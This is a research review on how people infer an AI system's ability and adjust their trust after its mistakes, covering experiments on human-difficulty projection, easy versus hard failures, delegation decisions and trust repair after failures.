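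A made-up case shows the size of the effect. At first, a user thinks an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong agent fails 2 percent of easy tasks and 40 percent of hard ones, while a weak agent fails 20 percent of easy tasks and 80 percent of hard ones. The user then sees the agent fail once.

| Task failed | Strong agent's failure rate | Weak agent's failure rate | Chance that the agent is strong |
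|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 2% | 20% | 2 / 22 = 9% |
| Hard for people | 40% | 80% | 40 / 120 = 33% |
| Either, if human difficulty makes no difference | 15% | 45% | 15 / 60 = 25% |

The bottom row describes systems whose failures are unrelated to what people find hard. For these systems, the chance that the agent is strong falls from 50 to 25 percent after a failure, whether the task was easy or hard. A user who projects human difficulty onto such a system will judge it too harshly after an easy failure (9 percent instead of 25) and too leniently after a hard one (33 percent). That judgment also affects what the user expects on tasks they haven't seen the system attempt. If the failure rates in the first two rows were right, the agent's chance of solving a new hard task would be 40 percent before the user had seen any results, 33 percent after a hard failure and 24 percent after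 an easy one.

The argument depends heavily on strong agents almost never failing easy tasks. Suppose that every agent, strong or weak, also fails a random 10 percent of the tasks it would otherwise have got right. The strong agent now fails 11.8 percent of easy tasks and the weak one 28 percent. The chance that an agent is strong is then 30 percent after it fails an easy task and 36 percent after it fails a hard one, so the large gap between the two has nearly disappeared. If Schneier and Sanders are right that language models err at seemingly random times, an absurd mistake is poor evidence of how able a model is, although it does show that the model makes such mistakes.

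### Beliefs about 414 mathematics problems

Dreyfuss and Raux first tested whether people apply human difficulty to AI. They used their 414 school mathematics problems, measuring each one's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. In the main part of the experiment, 222 participants judged how likely a randomly chosen person was to have answered a problem correctly, and 911 judged the same for ChatGPT. All of them tried ten problems themselves and earned a little money for accurate predictions. The people judging humans heard nothing about AI, and those judging ChatGPT heard nothing about human test-takers, so neither group had a reason to think the study compared the two.

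Participants gave ChatGPT an average 80 percent chance of answering correctly, compared with 64 percent for a person. But they expected it to struggle with the same problems people do, giving it about 90 percent on the easiest and about 65 percent on the hardest. ChatGPT, in its August 2023 version based on GPT-3.5, answered just over 82 percent correctly, and its accuracy was almost unrelated to how hard people found the problems. Participants therefore overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

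For each 10-point rise in difficulty, participants expected accuracy to fall by 6.7 percentage points for a person and 3.2 for ChatGPT. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that the expected drop is smaller for ChatGPT because people think machines are better at mathematics in general, and a very able agent does well even on hard problems. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about humans, the expected drop for a person was 3.5 points, close to the figure for ChatGPT. If so, people may project human difficulty onto AI almost completely, rather than by about half, as one might conclude from the first two figures alone.

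The researchers also gave the problems to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. For each 10 points of human difficulty, GPT-4's accuracy fell by roughly 1 percentage point and Bard's by roughly 3. Bard's accuracy fell at almost exactly the rate that participants expected of ChatGPT. If the researchers had asked about Bard, people would still have overestimated it, since it solved only about two thirds of the problems, but they would have been right about how quickly its accuracy fell. The participants had no way to tell which of these systems ChatGPT resembled, so their guess was more sensible than ChatGPT's flat results make it look.

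In the second part of the experiment, participants saw the agent succeed or fail at one problem and then revised their prediction for a different, hard problem. The failed problems had an average difficulty of 9 in the easy condition and 77 in the hard one. Participants in the ChatGPT group also saw a screenshot of its answer, because some of its mistakes were difficult to believe.

As the model predicts, an easy failure lowered expectations more than a hard failure did. The fitted slopes imply a difference of only about 5 percentage points for ChatGPT, compared with about 11 for a person. In this experiment, projection affected expectations of ChatGPT more after successes than after failures. Solving a hard problem raised them by about 13 points more than solving an easy one.

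The design may have hidden part of the effect of failures. Participants had to predict ChatGPT's performance on a hard problem, and they may have thought that a mistake in simple arithmetic had little bearing on it. Dreyfuss and Raux raise this possibility. They chose hard problems for the prediction because most people already think ChatGPT has a nearly 100 percent chance of solving easy ones, so seeing it succeed could hardly raise their estimate. Seeing it fail could still lower their estimate considerably, so an experiment on failures alone could have used easy problems.

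### Sixty decisions to delegate

Judging AI by a single ability score should also affect what people use it for. Suppose a manager judges ability this way and gives an AI system only the tasks that people find hard. If the system beats the staff, the manager concludes that it is better at everything and gives it the easy tasks too. If it does worse, the manager concludes that it is worse at everything and stops using it. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, under full projection, using AI for only one kind of task is never stable. Using it for no tasks is always stable, because a manager who never tries AI sees nothing that could correct a low opinion of it.

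The argument also extends to a technology that improves over time. A projecting firm starts using AI later than it should because it ignores a system that is already better than its staff at one kind of task but much worse at another. Once the system's overall record looks good enough, the firm adopts it for everything, including tasks that people still do better.

In one experiment, participants were given 60 problems, half easy and half hard. People solved about 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI system solved 66 percent of each. For every problem, participants chose whether to give it to a person or to the AI system, then saw whether the one they chose had solved it. At the end, they decided who would handle ten more easy problems and ten more hard ones. The best choice was a person for the easy problems and the AI system for the hard ones.

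Some participants saw a humanlike version of the AI system, named "Morgan", and others saw a plain "black box". The researchers expected the humanlike version to strengthen projection. In the final decision, 34 percent of the Morgan group assigned all the problems to the AI, compared with 15 percent of the black box group.

The groups had fewer than 60 people each, so the difference is roughly 20 people against 9. In an earlier sample of 309, full adoption was also less common with the black box, but the best choice was not more common. Many of those participants had misjudged which problems people found harder, since they never had to solve any. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore collected the smaller sample and told its participants which problems came from grade school and which from high school. The error also lowered the expected score only slightly. Giving everything to the AI system would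 produce 13.2 correct answers out of 20 on average, compared with 14.4 for the best choice and 10.1 for using people throughout.

Participants' final beliefs fit the theory less well than their choices did. Under the logistic model, someone who projected fully and used one ability score to explain a 66 percent success rate on both easy and hard problems would expect about 90 percent success on the easy ones and 42 percent on the hard ones. People who had worked with Morgan estimated 71 and 70 percent on average, which is nearly the same for both and close to the true rate. They rated humans at 72 percent on the easy problems, so giving those to Morgan must have seemed reasonable. The black-box group rated its system at 61 percent on the easy problems and humans at 69. Participants may therefore have given Morgan more work partly because its humanlike presentation made them more optimistic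 about it. The difference in full adoption remained after the researchers adjusted for initial beliefs, but that doesn't rule out an effect of final beliefs.

Differences in belief between participants are better evidence for the single ability score. In the earlier sample, participants who thought Morgan was good at easy problems also tended to think it was good at hard ones. This link was much weaker for the black box, and after 60 problems it was no longer statistically significant. By then the link had also weakened for Morgan, so people in both groups were learning to judge the two kinds of problem separately.

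### Equally useless answers from a parenting chatbot

The experiment with Dewey, ParentData's chatbot, compares humanlike and alien mistakes most directly. Both replies in a pair fail the same question, so difficulty plays no part. Dreyfuss and Raux instead assume that users project similarity. They define a wrong answer's reasonableness as how similar people judge it to be to the closest useful answer. If a more able adviser's mistakes tend to be closer to the right answer, then a mistake far from it is stronger evidence of a poor adviser, just as failing an easy problem is in the mathematics experiment.

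The researchers showed 905 parents and prospective parents five real exchanges with Dewey. Everyone saw the same first three, which contained useful answers. In the last two, 451 participants saw the more reasonable failures and 454 saw the less reasonable ones. For example, when a parent asked whether it was safe to eat chicken salad while pregnant, the more reasonable failure was an answer about washing salad leaves, and the less reasonable one was about the risks of chicken liver.

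After each exchange, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and estimated the chance that Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly. Trust and the estimates fell in both groups after the failures, but trust fell 75 percent more, and the estimates 80 percent more, among participants who saw the less reasonable failures. After one failure, their trust was already about 0.8 points lower than the other group's, and their estimates about 14 percentage points lower.

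The participants then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a list of parenting articles. Of those who had seen the more reasonable failures, 49 percent chose the chatbot, compared with 39 percent of the others. Few people used it afterwards. Among those who chose the chatbot link and had not known the website before, about 14 in the first group and 4 in the second asked it a question within three weeks. This difference is barely statistically significant, and with so few people it is much weaker evidence than the choice of link.

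In all five pairs, the more reasonable reply also had a slightly higher average rating for usefulness. The gap averaged about 0.3 on the five-point scale and was largest for the chicken salad question, at 2.69 against 2.12. None of the gaps was statistically significant, but with about 26 raters per reply, only a large one would have been. The researchers still found the effect after adjusting for usefulness, and such a small difference seems unlikely to explain a drop in trust that was 75 percent larger.

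Even the "reasonable" failures were not very reasonable. Raters estimated the chance that a sensible person would misunderstand the question in the same way. Their estimates averaged about 30 percent for the more reasonable replies and 20 percent for the less reasonable ones. A mistake that most people would readily forgive in a human adviser might have reduced trust in Dewey even less.

### Whether the inference is a mistake

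In their paper, Dreyfuss and Raux decline to say whether projection is an error. Raux was less neutral in an interview for *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (Zaino, 2025), where he said that it leads people to "overreact to both hard successes and easy mistakes". "Overreact" fits ChatGPT's results on the 414 problems, where a problem's difficulty for humans barely predicted how ChatGPT did on it, but those results don't show that people overreact to AI in general.

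The paper argues that projection is useful because it is quick. Users who assume that tasks hard for people are also hard for an AI system can form an opinion of it after a handful of answers, though that opinion may be wrong. If they assumed nothing, they would have to test the system on every kind of task before relying on it, and would miss out on its help in the meantime. The researchers compare this to hearing a foreigner make basic grammatical mistakes. Listeners can reasonably take such mistakes as a possible sign of poor education in a native speaker, but they will often be wrong if they judge a foreigner the same way.

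The inference is sound only if easy failures help distinguish better systems from worse ones. Results from the three models that took the mathematics problems allow a rough check. On problems as easy as those in the experiment's easy condition, the fitted lines give failure rates of about 3 percent for GPT-4 and 28 percent for Bard. On problems as hard as those in the hard condition, the rates were about 10 and 49 percent. If a user had initially thought they were equally likely to be using either model, they should have put the chance that it was GPT-4, the better one, at roughly 1 in 10 after an easy failure and 1 in 6 after a hard one. Projection would therefore have moved this user's estimate in the right direction. For Bard and the older ChatGPT, however, the same calculation gives almost the same chances after an easy failure as after a hard one. The estimates are imprecise enough that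 chance could explain either result.

A strange failure may be a sign of low ability in Dewey's case too. Dreyfuss and Raux reason that how strange a failure looks should not affect anyone's opinion of Dewey, because it always gives the closest match by its own measure of similarity. But a parent who has just started using Dewey does not know how good that measure is. A chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food may well have a worse measure than one that confuses two questions about car seats, and would then give more wrong answers. Dewey's measure is also related to human judgments of similarity, though not identical to them. Testing whether strange failures indicate a worse chatbot would require comparing many chatbots, and this experiment used only one.

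Dewey was usually helpful, so the parents who lost the most trust probably judged it least accurately. They were also pessimistic because the researchers had chosen three successes and two failures. Anyone who took those five exchanges as typical would have underestimated Dewey, however reasonable its mistakes were.

### How closely AI difficulty follows human difficulty

The flat results for ChatGPT come from a 2023 model, and Dreyfuss and Raux do not present them as a general finding. Later studies of written tests mostly find that models do worse on questions that people find harder, but not consistently enough to treat the two kinds of difficulty as interchangeable. *RIDE* (2025) compared people's difficulty ratings for competition mathematics problems with language models' average accuracy. The rank correlation was −0.52, where −1 would mean that accuracy always fell as rated difficulty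 rose and 0 would mean no relation.

The strength of the link between question difficulty for models and for humans depends on the test. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025), the probability that models assigned to the right answer correlated with pupils' success on one set of reading questions, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.56. On the scales of an American national school assessment, the correlations were low and few were statistically significant. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews this line of work and reports that models can preserve much of the human ranking of question difficulty, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests.

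Researchers can see a stronger link than users can between a model's performance on a question and how hard people find it. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) studied questions from two American medical licensing exams. On the physician assistant exam, the probability a model gave to the correct option correlated at up to 0.39 with how hard candidates found the question. Whether the model answered correctly, which is all a user normally learns, correlated at 0.27 at most.

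How closely a model's difficulties match people's also depends on the kind of model. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested people and small models on code deliberately made hard to read. Across tasks, the accuracy of models trained to reason step by step had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.47 with human accuracy, while models trained mainly for coding or for following instructions showed no significant correlation. The most accurate model was not the one whose difficulties were most like people's.

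People can sometimes tell which version of a task is harder for a machine but misjudge which kind of task is hardest for it. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) paired sentences that people find confusing with simpler versions. Models generally did worse on the confusing ones, as people do. But they did worse than human performance would suggest on garden-path sentences, which lead the reader to a wrong interpretation early on.

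Correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, like the 0.30 to 0.34 that LeGris and colleagues found on the ARC puzzles, would justify only partial projection. In the made-up case above, if failures depended only partly on human difficulty, a strong agent might fail 8 percent of easy tasks and 25 percent of hard ones, while a weak agent might fail 32 percent and 60 percent. The chance that the agent was strong would then be 20 percent after failing an easy task and 29 percent after failing a hard one. Failing the easy task is still the worse sign, but by a much smaller margin than it would be for a person.

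Human difficulty seems to become a poorer guide to a model's performance as models improve. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles and grouped the puzzles by how many of three human judgments had been correct. One small Dutch model solved 5 percent of the puzzles that all three had missed and 25 percent of those that all three had got right, roughly as a user would expect if they assumed that models and people find the same puzzles hard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the puzzles that all three had missed. The researchers inspected these puzzles by hand and could not find a single reason for its success.

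*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that researchers could predict from a model's internal activity how hard people would find a competition mathematics problem, even when that difficulty no longer predicted whether the model would fail. When models used more extended reasoning, its length also followed human difficulty more closely than it followed their own chance of failing. Users may therefore take long reasoning as a sign that a model is struggling, when it may show only that the problem is hard for people.

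How hard people find a task can also be a poor guide to how hard a model will find it when the task is grading answers rather than giving them. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pooled studies of models that grade pupils' short answers and found that agreement between human graders did not reliably predict how well a model agreed with them. Human graders disagree when a question or its marking scheme is vague, whereas a model may have trouble with a child's spelling.

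The widest gap is in vision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested people and models on 85 visual puzzles of 17 kinds, such as counting the separate shapes in an image or the areas enclosed by lines. Three people averaged 96.1 percent. In July 2026, the best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6 percent, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5 percent despite its strength in reasoning and coding. A user who projects human patterns of ability onto a model would take failure on such a puzzle as strong evidence of low ability. But if a user thought they were equally likely to have either of these two models and saw it fail one puzzle, they should still put the chance that it was GPT-5.5 at 48 percent, because both models fail so often that one failure hardly distinguishes them. The failure is also no reason to doubt the code that either model writes.

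*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) concludes from gaps like these that people's intuitions about how AI performance carries over from one task to another are "dramatically off the mark". That is fair for the visual puzzles but too strong for reading tests and competition mathematics, where the intuition is crude but better than nothing. The criticism also applies only when people use a model's performance on one task to judge it on another. If someone needs a model to count the shapes in images and it miscounts them, they are right to trust it less with the next image, however easy the task is for people and however capable the model is in general.

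## Whether mistakes on easy tasks cost more trust

If people assume that tasks they find hard are also hard for a machine, they should lose more trust in it when it fails an easy task than when it fails a hard one. Researchers can test this by keeping the number of mistakes the same and changing which tasks the machine fails. An early study of automated aids supports the prediction and a 2026 study of generative AI does not, but the two results conflict less than they seem to.

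### Missed targets on easy trials

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people look for targets with an automated aid. In their first study, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In the second, it made errors only on difficult trials for some people and on both kinds for others. The researchers also varied whether the aid missed targets or raised false alarms.

In both studies, people whose aid had made errors on easy trials trusted it less. They also disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where people most need help. In the first study, they clearly miscalibrated their trust by generalizing from its errors on easy trials, even though the aid that missed easy targets had not missed any difficult ones.

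Their own performance suffered as a result. Madhavan and colleagues found that these people lowered their decision criterion, so they needed less evidence to report a target. This makes sense after misses, since someone who no longer believes an aid when it finds nothing will start to see targets in doubtful cases. False alarms had a similar effect, although one might expect the opposite. How easy the trial was apparently mattered more than which type of error the aid made.

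### Noticing a mistake and judging it

Errors on easy tasks could reduce trust more than errors on hard tasks because people may notice them more often, or because people may think worse of the system once they notice them. Only the second explanation involves an inference about the system's ability. If only the first explanation is right, errors on hard tasks reduce trust little because people overlook them, and overlooked errors are a hazard.

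Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, collected data that help to separate the two. They took sentences in which people had described a laptop or a jacket they wanted to buy, and asked 54 crowd workers which product each sentence described. They called a sentence easy if every worker got it right, difficult if about 70 to 80 percent did, and impossible if about 40 to 60 percent did. A sentence about pockets and a hood is easy. "I am going to buy a new cheap one" is impossible, because it fits both products equally well. (The writer wanted a laptop.)

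The researchers then showed 225 other people 30 sentences each, with a product label on every sentence, and asked whether each label was correct. They had written the labels by hand to imitate five classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. Three of the classifiers labelled the same mixture of ten easy, ten difficult and ten impossible sentences. Each got eight wrong, for an accuracy of 73 percent, and they differed only in which kind of sentence they got wrong.

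At the end, people estimated how many of the labels had been correct. Their estimates averaged 66 percent when the mistakes were on easy sentences, 73 percent when they were on difficult ones and 78 percent when they were on impossible ones. People's judgments of the individual labels suggest a simpler explanation for these differences than an extra penalty for easy mistakes. The table converts the published percentages into average numbers of labels out of 30.

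| Classifier's mistakes | Labels people rejected | Labels people later estimated were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Eight, on easy sentences | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| Eight, on difficult sentences | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| Eight, on impossible sentences | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| None, same 30 sentences | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| None, 30 easy sentences | 0.3 | 1.5 |

People caught nearly all of the easy mistakes, about half of the difficult ones and about three of the eight impossible ones. Several explained that they agreed with the label when in doubt. Those who saw the easy mistakes also rejected about three correct labels on the ambiguous sentences, so they rejected nearly 11 labels in total, although only eight were wrong.

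Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes weigh more heavily because people recall them more easily. If so, people who saw easy mistakes should have remembered more errors than they had marked. But they remembered slightly fewer, while every other group remembered more. The number of errors they noticed could therefore be enough to explain the low estimate of 66 percent.

Participants' estimates of how many errors the classifier made don't show how bad they thought each error was, but they also rated its performance from 1 to 7. The average ratings after mistakes on easy cases (5.29) and difficult ones (5.49) did not differ significantly. Only the rating after mistakes on impossible cases (5.87) was clearly higher, and many people would not call those mistakes.

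The experiment differs from everyday use in two ways. The researchers did not tell people whether a person or a machine had chosen the labels, so the results may apply to any labeller. They also made people check every label, which few users do. This matters because giving feedback on a system can itself change how accurate people think it is, as the title of *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) indicates.

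Results from a very different task also suggest that noticing the error matters. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 people a picture, a short scenario and an AI model's moral verdict on it, with the model's reasoning. The researchers had planted errors in some of the reasoning by leaving out a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

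| Planted error | People who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Missing steps reduced trust the least and were also the hardest to spot. For every extra 10 percent of people who reported an error, trust was about 0.15 to 0.2 points lower than for the error-free reasoning, and this ratio was similar for all three kinds of error. The ratios should have differed more if people had found an invented detail much worse than a missing step. This evidence is indirect, though, because trust was most closely related to agreement with the verdict. People who disliked a verdict may have both distrusted the model and looked harder for faults in its reasoning.

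Trust seems to depend partly on how people judge a mistake, not only on whether they notice it. In Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment, the researchers pointed out ChatGPT's failures, so participants could not overlook them. An easy failure still lowered expectations somewhat more than a hard one.

### Bids for a tool that fails easy tasks

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues also made sure people knew about the failures. They had 577 American adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written prompts. The simplest diagram had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes and a complication such as a fork. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. In the strangest condition, it failed the five simplest diagrams and drew the five most complex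 ones correctly.

Before each attempt, participants guessed whether the tool would succeed, earning 10 cents for a correct guess. They then saw a summary of how often it had failed. In the second phase, they bid money for the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

For each new diagram, the computer drew a random price. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and wrote a prompt for the tool. Bids determined only whether people bought the chance to write a prompt, not how much they paid, so nobody gained by bidding more or less than they thought the chance was worth. The researchers withheld the results until the end so that participants could not learn from them.

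Participants bid less after seeing more mistakes, with averages of 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the failed tasks were easy or hard made little difference. Participants bid an average of 23 cents after seeing easy failures and 25 after seeing hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.161). The difference did not grow when the tool made several errors instead of one.

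This is strong evidence against a large penalty for easy mistakes, because the researchers had predicted one, registered the prediction in advance and measured reliance with real money. It is weaker evidence against a small penalty, because nothing changed the bids much. Someone who cares only about average winnings should bid 45 cents for a tool that succeeds 90% of the time and 25 cents for one that succeeds half the time, a drop of 20 cents. Actual bids fell by 6 cents. Some caution was reasonable, since participants had to write the prompts themselves, but smaller differences are hard to detect when bids change so little.

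Based on pilot data, the researchers expected their sample to give them a more than 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in bids of about 5 cents. Two extra errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents. The results therefore do not rule out a penalty for easy failures as large as the penalty for two extra errors.

One registered test appears to favour a large penalty for easy failures, but it could have given the same result even if difficulty made no difference. The researchers compared people who had seen three easy failures with people who had seen five hard ones, to check whether the easy failures did at least as much damage, allowing a margin of 5 cents. The result fell within that margin, but two extra errors made a difference of less than 5 cents anyway. A second comparison, between one easy failure and three hard ones, narrowly missed the threshold.

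The questionnaire results differed from the bids. Before and after the tasks, participants rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity", which measure *performance expectancy*, or how useful people expect AI to be for them. Easy failures reduced these ratings by 0.09 points more than hard failures did (p = 0.036). This test was one-sided, like the one for bids, and a two-sided test would have given p ≈ 0.07. The statements concern AI in general, so people may have thought slightly less of AI after easy failures without changing their opinion of the tool they used.

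### Failures that people expect and failures that they can predict

To explain their result, Anthis and colleagues distinguish two properties of the boundary between what a tool can and can't do. *Alignment* here means how well the boundary matches what the user expected, and *clarity* means how certain the user is about where it lies. Alignment makes clarity easier to achieve, because a user whose expectations are roughly right needs only a few examples to learn the boundary. But a user can also learn an unexpected boundary, through long experience or because the pattern of failures is easy to notice.

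One account is that a strange pattern of mistakes puts people off mainly when it leaves them unsure what will fail next. People don't mind that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but useless for conversation, because they already know this. In the diagram experiment, failures on easy diagrams went against expectations, but their pattern was no harder to see than that of failures on hard ones. The researchers had shown the diagrams roughly in order of complexity, so the failures came together at one end. Madhavan and colleagues suggested in 2006 that operators be told specifically where an aid is weak, which fits this account well.

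The distinction is plausible but untested, because the experiment did not vary clarity. Anthis and colleagues suggest varying it by tying errors to something obscure, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels, or by making them random. They expect obscure errors to reduce reliance more than strange ones.

Bids for individual diagrams could provide an earlier check. If people had learned that the tool failed simple diagrams, they should have bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones. In an average over diagrams of mixed complexity, these low and high bids would offset each other, so the average could be the same for both groups even if participants had reacted strongly to which tasks the tool failed.

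### When only the user thinks the machine is wrong

Outside the laboratory, people can often rely only on their own opinion to judge whether a machine has made a mistake. To study this situation, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the source of the advice.) An "AI Assistant" then said which side of 21 was more likely, and participants could revise their estimates. Participants did this 160 times without being told the correct answers.

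The researchers looked for rounds in which the assistant would have seemed obviously wrong. In these rounds, the participant was at least 90 percent sure, the assistant contradicted them, and they changed their estimate by no more than 5 percentage points. The participant also had to have changed at least one earlier estimate, which excluded people who had ignored the assistant from the start. Participants revised their estimates 10.7 percent of the time on the photograph after such a round, compared with 22.0 percent otherwise.

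Most of this difference probably comes from differences between the participants. A round counts as one of these only if the participant ignored the assistant, so people who usually ignore it have more such rounds and are also likely to ignore it on the next photograph. When the researchers controlled for the person, the round, the new advice and the participant's initial estimate for the new photograph, the difference shrank from 11.3 percentage points to 0.7 and was no longer significant. A second measure, the average movement towards the assistant's advice, still showed a small effect of 0.7 points (p = 0.021), down from 3.5 before the controls.

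The experiment also shows that people don't always blame the machine when it contradicts something that seems obvious. Some participants gave a probability of 10 percent or less that a person was over 21, and then heard from the assistant that over 21 was more likely. On average, they raised their estimate from 2.5 to 31.8 percent. Many evidently suspected that they had made the mistake themselves. This was sensible, because the assistant was right 76 percent of the time, while participants' initial estimates were on the correct side only 62 percent of the time. Users may lose little trust in a system after an apparent error on an easy task if they think the error is their own.

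### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in whether people could weigh a system's successes against its failures. When the total number of mistakes is fixed, a system that fails more easy tasks must also solve more hard ones. Solving hard tasks is impressive, which can offset the harm from failing easy ones. The two effects cancel exactly in the logistic model that examiners use.

Suppose a strong agent solves 95 percent of easy tasks and 27 percent of hard ones, while a weak agent solves 73 percent and 5 percent. A user initially thinks the agent they are using is equally likely to be strong or weak.

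| What the user sees | Chance that the agent is strong |
|---|---|
| Fails an easy task | 16% |
| Fails a hard task | 43% |
| Fails an easy task and solves a hard one | 50% |
| Solves an easy task and fails a hard one | 50% |

The strong agent fails the easy task and solves the hard one with a probability of 5 percent times 27 percent. For the weak agent, it is 27 percent times 5 percent, which is the same, so the result does not help the user to tell them apart. The same is true of longer records. An agent with ability θ produces a particular record of successes and failures with the following probability:

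e^(θ × number of tasks solved − total difficulty of the tasks solved) / product over all tasks of (1 + e^(θ − difficulty))

The denominator is the same for every record on the same tasks, and θ appears in the numerator only with the number of tasks solved. Two agents that solve the same number of tasks should therefore get the same estimate of ability, whichever tasks they failed.

Participants in the diagram experiment could thus have assumed that diagrams hard for people were also hard for the tool, and still have bid the same after failures on easy and hard diagrams. The null result therefore contradicts human projection less directly than it seems to. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw only one result before they revised their predictions, so no other result could offset a failure on an easy task.

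The effects no longer cancel if people can't see the successes on hard tasks. Someone who can't make out a faint target doesn't know that an aid was right about it unless they find out afterwards, but they can see that it missed an obvious one. This could help explain the loss of trust in the target-detection studies.

The effects of a machine's successes and failures on trust also don't cancel out if people give failures more weight. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people tried to recognise images they had seen earlier, received a recommendation from an automated aid and then gave a final answer. Over 40 trials, the aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did.

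The summary of results may also have reduced the effect of difficulty in the diagram experiment. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021), people predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. The first 20 cases were ones where most people felt sure of their answer. Three models agreed with the majority in 40, 70 and 100 percent of these cases. People who knew nothing about a model's accuracy relied on it more in later cases if it had agreed with them more often.

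In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told people the model's overall accuracy before the later cases. Reliance then depended mostly on that figure and no longer on agreement. Participants in Anthis and colleagues' study also saw the tool's error rate just before bidding, which most chatbot users never see, so they had less reason to infer how good the tool was from the kind of mistake it made.

A third experiment by Lu and Yin suggests that people consider where a model succeeds as well as where it fails. When the model disagreed with people in cases where they felt sure, they relied on it less if they had mostly agreed with it in other cases where they felt sure. These disagreements had no effect on their reliance if they had mostly agreed with the model in cases where they felt unsure.

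The use of bids is a less convincing explanation for the null result, because the kind of mistake can affect how much money people stake. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people bet on an AI system's answers to trivia and mathematics questions. After the system had been confidently wrong about one type of question, people bet less on both types, but the drop for the other type was only a little over half as large. The problem with the diagram bids may have been that they changed so little even with the number of errors.

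Familiarity with AI may also affect how people react to easy failures. In an exploratory analysis, Anthis and colleagues divided participants by how often they read or watched anything about AI, from news to films. Among those who rarely or never did, people who had seen five easy failures bid significantly less than people who had seen five hard ones. Other participants showed no such difference. After five easy failures, those who rarely or never followed AI bid 9 cents less than those who followed it more. In the whole sample, the gap between people who had seen one error and people who had seen five was smaller than that.

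This result remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but it appeared only after five errors, and each condition averaged fewer than 100 people before the researchers divided them further. If the result is real, people who follow AI may have heard about enough strange failures that another one no longer surprises them. Enthusiasm for AI is a less likely explanation, because enthusiasts should also have bid more after failures on hard tasks.

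## Restoring trust after a mistake

When a chatbot gives a bad answer, what it does next may affect whether the user comes back. Trust repair is any attempt to restore trust after a mistake. Most experiments test four kinds, which researchers borrowed from studies of how people regain each other's trust. *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022), a survey of 22 studies of human-robot interaction (HRI), defines all four. An apology expresses remorse and admits guilt. A denial rejects the blame and points to another cause. An explanation gives the reason for the failure, such as a badly calibrated sensor. A promise commits the machine to doing better next time.

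Esterwood and Robert also classify the failures. In a failure of ability, their term for competence, a machine performs worse than people expected. In a failure of integrity, it seems dishonest, for example by acting against a teammate after promising not to. Their classification includes failures of benevolence, which suggest ill will, but they found no robot study that had examined them.

### What each repair has to overcome

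A single lie is much stronger evidence that a person is dishonest than a single lapse is that they are incompetent, because competent people often make mistakes. An apology for a lapse therefore admits little, while an apology for a lie confirms that the person was dishonest.

An alien mistake is a failure of competence, but users who assume that the same tasks are hard for machines and people may react to it more as they would to a lie. They think a good system hardly ever fails an easy task, so an apology only confirms that this one failed. A promise to do better may not help much either, because users who can't imagine how the system went wrong will struggle to see how it could improve.

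A denial works only if the user has some doubt about what happened. Esterwood and Robert point out that a denial restored trust in a study that described the failure in audio stories, but not in one that showed the failure on video. After a humanlike mistake by a chatbot, users may wonder whether they worded the question badly. They have little reason to suspect their wording if the chatbot answers a question about car seats with information about baby food.

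An explanation can restore more trust after an alien mistake than after a humanlike one. In the made-up case of the strong and weak agents, the user's estimate that the agent was strong fell from 50 percent to 9 percent after an easy failure and to 33 percent after a hard one. If the user then learns that a corrupted file caused the failure and that any system would have failed with it, the estimate should return to 50 percent in both cases, a gain of 41 points after the easy failure and 17 after the hard one. But if the explanation is that the system has a lasting weakness, the user has no reason to expect better next time.

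The robot studies don't test these predictions directly, and their results conflict. The table shows how many of the studies in Esterwood and Robert's review found each effect on trust.

| Repair | Restored trust | Did not restore trust | Reduced trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Denial | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Promise | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Explanations did worst, although one of the five unsuccessful ones came from a study with only 18 participants, which could easily have missed an effect. Another study found that explanations worked less well after more severe failures.

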